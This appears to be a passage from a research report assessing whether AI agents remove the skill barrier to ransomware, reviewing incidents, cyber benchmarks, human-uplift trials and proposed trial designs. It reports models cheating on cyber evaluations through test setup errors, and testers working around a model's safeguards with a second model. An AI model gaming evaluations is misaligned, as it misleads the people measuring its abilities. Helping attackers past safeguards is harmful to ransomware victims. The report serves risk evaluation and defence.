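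The real objection to the number is the missing evidence. A commercial interest doesn't make a number wrong, and most companies that investigate ransomware have one. But relabelling could produce a large figure. For example, someone who called The Gentlemen AI-enabled because one member had used a chatbot to make a logo could count all 412 of the group's listed victims as victims of AI-enabled attacks.

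An accurate count of AI involvement still wouldn't show how often AI removes a skill barrier. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, 84 involve AI. In 80 of those, competent crews use it to polish emails or work faster, and could have carried out the attacks without it. In the other four, the attackers succeed because of AI, as they could neither have done the work themselves nor bought help. AI is involved in 84% of the attacks but removes a skill barrier in 4%.

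To find those four attacks, an investigator would need to know what each attacker could already do and what other help was available, which surveys of victims can't show.

### Which barriers look weaker

| Barrier suggested by the chats | Evidence from the incidents | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a technical fault without asking a colleague | Agents in both cases answered failed commands with new attempts, often in under two minutes | Much weaker |
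| Carrying out a series of known steps inside a network | JADEPUFFER's agent did so on neglected systems, and 3AM's helped to link several schools | Weaker, especially against poor defences |
| Getting into a network in the first place | Cheap tools find old weaknesses quickly, but JADEPUFFER's agent arrived with a password | Somewhat weaker |
| Noticing that a plan makes no sense | JADEPUFFER's agent apparently lost a key and worked around a missing file | Still standing |
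| Choosing a victim and getting paid | People chose JADEPUFFER's victim, and no one is known to have paid | Mostly untested |

The chats and the incidents differ most on the first barrier. qbit kept asking colleagues for tools and guidance, and in March 2026 Wick got useless advice from an AI while stuck in a victim's network. A few months later, agents were reading error messages on live systems and correcting their own commands. Those systems may have been easier than the network where Wick got stuck. Even so, frequent technical questions from juniors in a chat log are no longer good evidence that a newcomer needs a patient colleague.

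The next change may be in the market for access. Coker reports that Bob McArdle of TrendAI expects AI tools to reduce the value of what access brokers sell, because attackers will be able to get in themselves. If he is right, brokers' prices for ordinary access should fall, which would help beginners with little money. McArdle also expects more ransomware groups in 2027. However, he says that up to November 2026 AI had mainly made attacks faster and more efficient, without changing the overall process, from buying access to threatening to publish stolen data.

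Some groups already use chatbots for the early stages of negotiation, according to McArdle. That saves time, but victims still have to believe that the attacker can restore their data. They have less reason to believe it when an agent deletes databases and loses the key. If beginners' agents did this often, victims might become less willing to pay any attacker.

Judgement is harder to assess, because two visible blunders by one operator's agent are weak evidence of a general limit. The operator could correct the first with better software, and might correct the second with a better model or an instruction to check that a file exists. Collins would probably class both as relational knowledge, since a colleague could explain either in a sentence, but the operator had no one who knew to do so.

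Security companies are also more likely to write about an unusual attack than about an agent that ordinary defences stopped quickly, so the public cases can't show how often such attacks succeed. The best evidence against a skill barrier would be an attack in which a known novice obtained a ransom payment without buying access or working with an experienced partner. Neither JADEPUFFER nor the 3AM affiliate meets that description.

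## Checking what current AI cyber tests measure

People who investigate real attacks seldom learn how skilled the attacker was. AI testers know this because they choose the model, the task and any person using the model. But their tasks are usually smaller and tidier than a ransomware attack, so even an accurate result may have little relevance to ransomware.

| Kind of evidence | Who does the work | What success means for a skill barrier |
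|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge | A model, on one self-contained problem | The model has one of the skills an attacker needs |
| Cyber range | A model, on a practice network | The model can choose and combine several skills without guidance |
| Controlled trial | People, some with AI and some without | AI helps those people do more than they otherwise could |
| Expert model of bottlenecks | Experts, who estimate what each step of an attack costs | Nothing directly, but it identifies the skills most worth testing |

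### Isolated challenges

Most current AI cyber tests follow the "capture the flag" format of security competitions. The tester hides a piece of text in a system, and the model passes if it finds the text. A program can check the answer, so testers can run hundreds of attempts cheaply.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses such tasks to estimate how long a job a model can do alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. The institute fits an exponential curve to the best models' results:

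*horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m / doubling time)*

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon 5.9 times as long. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI can't tell how much further the model's abilities extend. The scale is also rough because experts timed only about a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

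The security-testing company Irregular got more uneven results when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. It succeeded on every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. The one skill that didn't improve was avoiding detection, which Black Basta had lacked. On challenges that involved it, the model succeeded only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

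Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real, up-to-date products with no planted flaws. It met the objective in 86 of 226 cases, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded in 63% of the easy cases, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the hardest category.

A high score can hide differences between models. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that newer benchmarks showed gaps between models that were not visible on older ones, where most models already scored near the top. Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a good example. Mythos 5.1 and the cheaper Opus 5 found flaws in open-source software equally often, in about 79% of attempts. But when Anthropic asked them to turn known browser flaws into working attack programs, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of attempts and Opus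 5 in 52%. That test left out some of the browser's usual protections.

In all of these tests, someone had already picked the problem and stated the goal, which at Conti was a team leader's job. A model that solves every challenge has the technical skill, but a novice using it still has to realise which problem needs solving. If a model fails, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't help an attacker, since an attacker who can't get into one company can try an easier one.

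### Practice networks

A cyber range removes some of that help. The agent gets a goal and has to work out the steps.

AISI built two ranges, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. None of the seven finished either range. A few months later AISI reported that an updated version of Mythos Preview had completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10.

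Ten attempts is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, and for 3 out of 10 from 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two models could be luck. The jump from no completions to several is more convincing, and simple arithmetic suggests why it came so suddenly. If an agent has the same independent chance *p* of getting through each step, then:

*P(finishing 32 steps) = p³²*

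An agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes the range 19% of the time, and one that is 98.4% reliable finishes 60% of the time. These figures ignore the fact that real agents can retry a failed step. But a small gain in reliability can still turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so a failure on a range goes out of date quickly.

These range results are stronger evidence about tacit skill than results from any isolated challenge. An agent that finishes a range has chosen the steps and carried them out, which probably took both a senior and a junior member at Conti. However, AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to the network. Access brokers sell roughly this kind of access, so the ranges don't test whether a beginner could manage without a broker.

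*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, covers both the break-in and the movement through company-like networks that follows. It reports that the leading models completed "a non-trivial fraction" of the tasks and sometimes altered their attack code to get past security software on individual machines. Such software blocks what it recognises, whereas a person defending a network might also phone a colleague, disconnect a server or lay a trap.

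There is a little evidence that skill on a cyber range carries over to real systems. AISI tested several models against its own research platform, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack combined five steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The exercise covered only one platform, and it was run by the platform's own engineers, who could tell a real finding from a false one.

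The newest figures come from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, released two months earlier, and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. It gives no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. According to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so the lead over OpenAI's model may not be meaningful, although the gain of nearly 15 points between the two Mythos models is.

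### A trial with 157 people

Only a trial with human participants measures uplift directly. AISI commissioned the largest such trial in this field from the research organisation RAND, to study lower-skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 157 participants access to leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the rest worked without AI. Everyone attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a whole attack. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

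On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of participants who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among the technically experienced. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

That doesn't prove that AI didn't help. Suppose 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without, and 48% of the first group finished compared with 30% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the result would be consistent with either no benefit or a very large one. The harder chains are even less informative, because a test that almost everybody fails can't distinguish useless help from help that falls just short.

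Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. That could matter for ransomware if some of Conti's short-term members were recruits who gave up. Among participants who finished a task, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though this difference wasn't significant either.

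RAND's next study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), made the trial look dated within a month. It tested Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers put no real cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a program hung.

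Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now do the same. That is probably right for these challenges, but they didn't test this with novices. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and what it looked like. In at least one case, the agent also used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. The researchers rightly treat this ability as worrying, but it also means that the agent didn't start that task from scratch.

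The comparison also changed two things at once, using newer models and replacing the chatbot with an agent. Using a chatbot may have held novices back more than the older models did, because they had to understand its advice, type the commands and report the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* similarly found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A trial of people with chatbots can therefore understate how much the same model would help someone who lets it do the work itself.

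Taken together, the two studies are good evidence that a lack of technical skill no longer stops people from attacking neglected, undefended machines.

### Finding the bottleneck

An attack needs many skills, and AI matters most where it supplies a scarce one. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, presents a method built on this idea. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. Black Basta is one of their examples of the malware kind. They then used records of past breaches, and experts' estimates of what each stage of some historical attacks had required, to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or knowledge.

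Next they picked 50 isolated challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge, solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (6%). Later models have scored much higher, and the ranking of skills has changed too, since GPT-6 Astra was weakest at avoiding detection. The tasks differ, so these results don't establish a trend. But Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that Gemini did better on detection because those tasks needed fewer long, perfectly typed commands, which newer models rarely have trouble with.

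The method is more durable than the scores. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of typical attacks much as economists track the price of a basket of groceries. For a saving in one stage:

*new cost = old cost × (1 − stage's share of the cost × cut in that stage's cost)*

Suppose breaking in makes up 60% of the cost of an extortion attack and bargaining 30%. If AI cuts the cost of breaking in by 90%, the whole attack costs 46% of what it did before, and bargaining accounts for nearly two-thirds of that. Further progress at breaking in could then save at most another 6% of the original cost.

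An estimate like this depends on how accurate the experts' guesses are, and it works better for established criminals than for beginners. Experts can estimate how many hours a stage takes someone who knows how to do it, but a novice may be unable to do it however long they spend. The sample of AI misuse also included state-linked hacking groups using Google's own models, and those groups have different needs from a ransomware affiliate's.

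The framework follows a standard seven-stage description of an attack, which ends when the attacker achieves a goal inside the network, such as taking data. An extortionist then has to bargain for a ransom, and most of the LockBit affiliates who reached that point in early 2025 never received one.

### What the developers' danger levels mean

AI companies use test results to decide how tightly to restrict a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a "Critical" level of cyber ability, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

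- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, which tested the same model in cooperation with OpenAI, reports no success against fully hardened targets. Both results can be true, because "well-protected" covers a wide range and the experts may have steered the model towards promising targets. Still, one browser and one operating system are limited public evidence that the model meets a definition requiring "many" systems. OpenAI may have assigned this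 level as a precaution.

Anthropic uses two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but needs human input to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model works entirely alone and develops new methods. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2. The two companies' labels aren't comparable, so the Tier 1 label doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 is much weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

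Neither company's upper level is a good measure of the skill barrier in ransomware, because both concern abilities that most affiliates never had or needed, such as inventing new methods of attack. Anthropic's description of Tier 1 is close to the help a junior at Conti got from a senior colleague. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model falls short of the developer's highest danger level even though it gives a beginner most of the technical help he needs.

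### Budgets, refusals and cheating

Testers usually limit how much text a model may read and write, measured in tokens (fragments of words). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each isolated task so that it can compare models over time, but says this limit understates what the models can do. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million, and each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of steps. In the study of seven models, larger budgets improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

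The smaller limit, 2.5 million tokens, costs far less than a criminal might spend. At Anthropic's basic prices for Mythos 5.2, 2.5 million tokens cost $20 to $100 and 100 million cost $800 to $4,000, depending on the mix of tokens the model reads and writes.

Refusals also lower scores. In the RAND trial, the models refused at least once for half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts. The *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), from the American consultancy Booz Allen, averages a score for finding flaws with a score for progress through an attack, and flags the models that refused to attack without special permission. A model that scored 100 for finding flaws but zero for attacking because it refused would get the same average as a model that never refused and scored 50 on both.

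Developers avoid this problem by testing with safeguards switched off, but then the scores overstate the capabilities most customers get. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.1 to the public as Fable 5.1. On most of Anthropic's services, Fable 5.1 passes suspicious cyber requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic expects the public version to be no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8.

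Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get around these safeguards and never got a complete, working attack program from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they produced one with a lot of manual work and the help of a second, weaker model. They were professionals who knew what they were trying to build. A novice would presumably have done worse, so safeguards can restore part of the skill barrier that the unrestricted model would remove.

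That protection lasts only until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stayed the same, open models would match Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. A joint British and American evaluation also found in July that another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models. Either way, a restricted model's test results are a fair guide to what criminals will soon be able to run themselves.

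Cheating instead pushes scores up. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that finds the flag through a mistake in the test's setup has shown some ingenuity, but not the skill the tester wanted to measure. Anthropic's card mentions a related weakness in one of its benchmarks, where the same model that takes the test also judges whether an attack used the intended flaw. Models may also have seen the answers during training. OpenAI worried about this after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, so it built another from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. The model again did much better than its predecessor.

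Independent testers can catch some of these problems if they get access. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this has happened with an Anthropic model. The published cyber results for Mythos 5.1 therefore come mostly from Anthropic and testers it hired.

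### The work that nobody tests

| Work seen in the leaked chats | How well the tests cover it |
|---|---|
| Writing and repairing software | Well |
| Finding and exploiting known weaknesses | Well |
| Moving through a network in many steps | Well, but mostly without defenders |
| Avoiding security products | Partly |
| Outwitting people who defend a network | Hardly at all |
| Keeping an operation going for weeks | Hardly at all |
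| Choosing a victim and bargaining | Hardly at all |
| Managing partners and suppliers | Not at all |
| Restoring a victim's data after payment | Hardly at all |

The tests best cover skills that a program can grade. A program can check whether an AI found a hidden flag, but judging how well it negotiated is harder because that depends on what the other side would have accepted.

Both RAND and AISI want tests with active defenders, and AISI is adding defences to its ranges. Such tests are expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Without active defenders, an agent can get full marks even if its activity would alert any competent security team. Yet Conti kept its attack teams on call because defenders might interrupt a break-in.

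The tests are also shorter than real attacks. The longest task in AISI's isolated suite would take an expert 12 hours, whereas a LockBit attack could take weeks. Attackers spent some of that time waiting, but an attacker who returns to a network after a week has to remember what he did and notice what has changed. Agents that finish a range in one sitting don't have to do either.

The closest thing to a test of the human side of cybercrime is AISI's framework for measuring how text-based AI models could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Persuasive writing is part of negotiating a ransom, but LockBit's more successful affiliates also had to judge what a company could afford and when to accept less. None of the benchmarks, ranges or trials described here measures that judgment, and none includes a supplier who sends worthless goods and disappears or a partner who tries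 to change the split halfway through an attack.

Restoring data gets slightly more attention. One task that Anthropic uses to check its safeguards requires the agent to encrypt a set of files so that the attacker can unlock them later, and a program verifies that it has done so. The agent in the JADEPUFFER attack would have failed this task because it apparently lost its only key. But the task ends once the files are locked, so it doesn't test what a paying victim needs, which is someone to unlock thousands of files on damaged systems with a tool that works.

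## Designing a test of whether AI removes a skill barrier

Tests without human participants are becoming too easy for AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's first ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, a setup error gave the model a head start, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

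The result makes it more plausible that an outsider could leave the technical work to an AI agent. But no outsider took part, so nobody knows how far one would have got, or whether hiring someone would have worked just as well. To find out, an evaluator has to decide which skill to test, whose skill it is, what to compare AI with, what to measure, and what result would count as removing the barrier.

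The test can run on a cyber range isolated from other people's systems, with volunteers, an invented company and dummy data. Participants can search for information on a separate computer.

### Naming the skill

"Hacking" is too broad to test. A better test would use a specific task that people in the leaked chats had to do and that an observer can see someone complete or fail. One example is working out why a step failed on an unfamiliar network without asking a colleague. Another is setting a ransom that a particular company could pay.

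Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. But the bottleneck may have moved since the leaks. Anthropic analysed accounts it had banned for misuse and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. It thinks "orchestration" now does, which roughly means directing AI through a whole operation. The analysis covered 832 accounts, banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and 13,873 recorded actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

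Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the analysis may miss beginners who tried something briefly and gave up. Even so, orchestration is worth testing separately, because if AI replaces the need for one skill with the need for another, testing only the first would make it look as if the barrier had gone.

Before collecting data, the evaluator should also write down how AI is supposed to help and list the ways this could go wrong, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. If AI is supposed to help by explaining error messages, participants with AI should fix more faults than those without it. If they fix no more faults but keep trying for longer, AI is probably helping their motivation instead.

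### Choosing whose skill to test

| Participant | Possible stand-in | What a large gain from AI would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | An adult with no technical training | AI could bring new people into ransomware |
| Ordinary technical worker | A programmer with no security experience | AI could replace much of the teaching that Conti gave recruits |
| Experienced affiliate | A professional penetration tester | AI makes existing attackers more productive |

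Averaging these people's results together could hide whether AI removes the skill barrier. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams got much more done with agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants.

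The competition doesn't appear to have assigned AI at random, so the weak teams that used agents may have differed from other weak teams in ways besides their use of AI. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing everyone's skill first and then randomly assigning AI within each skill level.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps at all. On a limited budget, it makes sense to put most participants in the outsider group, because the claim is about people who can't already do the work. A smaller group of experienced people working without AI can serve as the standard for comparison.

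Genuine outsiders are hard to recruit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most such studies will use college students, who tend to be motivated and already able to use AI. It also notes that uplift to groups matters, as well as uplift to individuals. Ransomware crews often work in twos and threes, so part of the test should use small teams. Teammates share what they learn, so the evaluator would have to give AI to whole teams and count each team as one result.

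### Setting the comparison

AI developers often leave the comparison vague. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examined the danger thresholds that three leading companies had published. Only Google DeepMind's cyber threshold specified a comparison, with the situation "without generative AI", and that wording doesn't settle whether the person may hire someone. OpenAI's threshold described what a model could do, and the version of Anthropic's policy that the paper examined had no cyber threshold.

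The largest laboratory trial of AI and novices did not let participants ask other people for help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison group that had search engines, videos and read-only access to discussion forums. The researchers blocked email and messaging and gave no guidance on the tasks. These conditions reasonably represent someone working alone in a laboratory, but not a ransomware affiliate, who can ask others for help.

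Criminals were buying skills like these long before AI agents. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls that the two men behind the 2016 Uber breach had hired a programmer to write a program that checked which leaked logins still worked. Using an AI agent to write it would have saved them a fee, but it wouldn't have removed a skill barrier.

A fair test therefore needs three groups:

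| Help available | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and manuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colleagues to ask | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowance for bought services | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent | No | No | Yes |

The uplift is the difference between groups B and C. Group A is included to show how much a study would overstate the uplift if it compared AI only with search.

The colleagues can be security professionals who answer messages when they have time, as Conti's senior staff did. The allowance is pretend money that participants spend on items from a fixed menu, such as an hour with a specialist, ready-made access to the practice network, or someone to handle the bargaining. Nobody buys anything from a real criminal. A few sellers should take the money and deliver something worthless, because this happened to Black Basta and a test with only honest sellers would make buying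 look too easy. Group C should pay for its AI use from the same allowance.

The test could compare several allowances, perhaps $0, $1,000 and $10,000, because AI might make a big difference to a novice with no money and almost none to one who can afford a specialist. That result would suggest that AI removes the barrier for poor novices but not for rich ones, who faced little barrier to begin with.

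Keeping AI away from groups A and B is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants may use AI after hours. Hong and colleagues supplied locked-down laptops and blocked AI on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported using AI occasionally, too few to change the study's conclusions. Wider use would hide part of AI's effect. If AI added 40 percentage points and 30% of the comparison group secretly got the full benefit, the measured gain would be only 28 points.

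### Measuring completion and recovery from surprises

Participants should count as completing the test only if they finish the whole job, which on the range includes reaching an agreement with someone playing the victim and then restoring the dummy data. They should get a goal but no list of steps, since knowing what to do next is part of the skill.

The biology trial is a useful model for such a test. Its 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions, unlimited attempts, and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished the main series of tasks. But Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, a difference that the final result alone would not have shown.

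Records of intermediate steps can mislead too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the AI group's laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials too, and only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempts. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

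Some of what looked like missing tacit skill was therefore bad advice from the AI. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer made several of the worst mistakes. A cyber test can distinguish missing skill from bad advice if observers record what participants did and which advice they followed.

To test recovery, the evaluator plants surprises. Some should be obvious, such as a manual that no longer matches the system. Others should cause no immediate trouble, such as a bought program that works in a demonstration but can't restore the data later. JADEPUFFER's agent was much better at the first kind. For each surprise, the evaluator records whether the participant noticed it, how long they took to deal with it and who or what helped:

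*recovery rate = surprises overcome / surprises met*

This rate can be unfair to good participants, who get further and so meet more of the difficult surprises. Starting everyone from the same few prepared points solves that. The surprises should also be new, so that neither the participants nor the model could have seen the answers.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that it is practical to measure how well people recover from obstacles. In a small randomised study, five people tried to reproduce the computer analyses in 20 scientific papers. They finished faster and recovered better from obstacles when they worked with an AI agent. But all five were co-authors of the study, so they knew what it was meant to find.

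Finishing a task with AI is different from learning to do it. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, studied six years of data from a student cybersecurity competition and argue that students can now get right answers without building the skill. In 2026, the median time to a student's first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. For this test, finishing with AI is enough, because a criminal who can do that doesn't need to learn the skill. A final task without AI would still be useful, because it would show whether the barrier comes back when an AI company closes someone's account.

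### Stating in advance what would count as removal

Without a standard set beforehand, people can read almost any result as support for what they already believe. In the biology trial, the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller; *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two, with eight and ten participants.

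For outsiders with a $1,000 allowance, an evaluator might decide that AI has removed the barrier if all of the following are true:

- Without AI, no more than 10% complete the job, even with colleagues and bought services.
- With AI, the completion rate is at least 30 percentage points higher.
- Outsiders with AI come within 10 points of experienced people without it.
- The gain holds on tasks with surprises that nobody has seen before.

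If only the first two are true, AI has lowered the barrier but not removed it. To conclude that AI has *not* removed it, the evaluator would need a confidence interval that rules out a 30-point gain. Any other result is inconclusive. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the third may be too strict, since a beginner can do a lot of harm without matching an expert. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones, as long as they publish them before the first participant starts.

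*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* puts less weight on this kind of test. It argues that there is no objective way to calculate the best study size, and favours large studies because they are more likely to reveal how people and AI actually work together. Observing this would help explain why participants succeed or fail, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know what result would change its mind.

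Researchers also need to decide in advance what kind of defenders the attackers will face. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, and that tests of attack alone leave this out. If half the attackers in the trial face defenders with AI and half face defenders without it, the results would show how much of the attackers' gain from AI remains when defenders also have it.

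### An invented example with five kinds of work

Imagine an attack that needs five kinds of work, all of them necessary. A beginner's chances of managing them are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. If the chances are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is their product:

*0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0072*

The second kind of work, getting into the network, is the weakest point. Suppose an AI agent raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, while paying an access broker would raise it to 0.7.

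| Work | Alone | With bought access | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Getting in | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Moving through the network | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Locking data so that it can be restored | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Getting paid | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole attack | 0.0072 | 0.0252 | 0.0288 |

AI quadruples a beginner's chance of success, from 0.72% to 2.88%, if the beginner would otherwise work alone. But if the beginner could already have paid for access, the baseline is 2.52% and the same AI adds only 0.36 percentage points.

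Even quadrupled, the total chance is below 3%, because the other four kinds of work are as hard as before. Modest help with all five would raise it more, to about 5.5% if AI multiplied each chance by 1.5. A test of one skill could therefore miss most of AI's effect.

Researchers use the same multiplication to estimate real risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware against small and large companies. They asked experts for each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps had succeeded. This avoids assuming that the steps are independent, since someone who is good at one step is often good at the next.

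Their models treat each step as a simple success or failure, a strong assumption, as they acknowledge, so a clumsy break-in that alerts the defenders still counts as a success. They also had trouble modeling the criminal market, because an access broker's work ends with a sale and the damage depends on what the buyer does next. A practice range with a menu of services could supply some of the missing numbers.

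The example also shows why it is impractical to test only whole attacks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a strict standard for new claims, under which chance alone would produce a positive result less than once in 200 trials. To have an 80% chance of meeting that standard, with one attempt per person, a trial would need roughly these numbers:

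| Comparison | Success rates | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attack, AI against working alone | 2.88% and 0.72% | 1,000 |
| Whole attack, AI against bought access | 2.88% and 2.52% | More than 50,000 |
| Getting in, AI against working alone | 80% and 20% | 20 |
| Getting in, AI against bought access | 80% and 70% | 500 |

Since nobody will run a trial with 100,000 people, a sensible plan would test each kind of work separately, from a prepared starting point and with as many people as possible. It would also include a smaller number of complete attempts, to check whether multiplying the separate results roughly predicts the overall result.

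### How repetition changes the answer

Attackers can try again. The earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, gives the beginner in the example these chances:

| Help | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.0072 | 7% | 51% |
| With bought access | 0.0252 | 23% | 92% |
| With AI | 0.0288 | 25% | 95% |

A beginner who makes ten attempts with AI's help succeeds at least once 25% of the time, compared with 51% for 100 unaided attempts. An agent that was no better than the beginner but allowed ten times as many attempts with the same resources would therefore help the beginner more than one that only quadrupled each attempt's chance of success.

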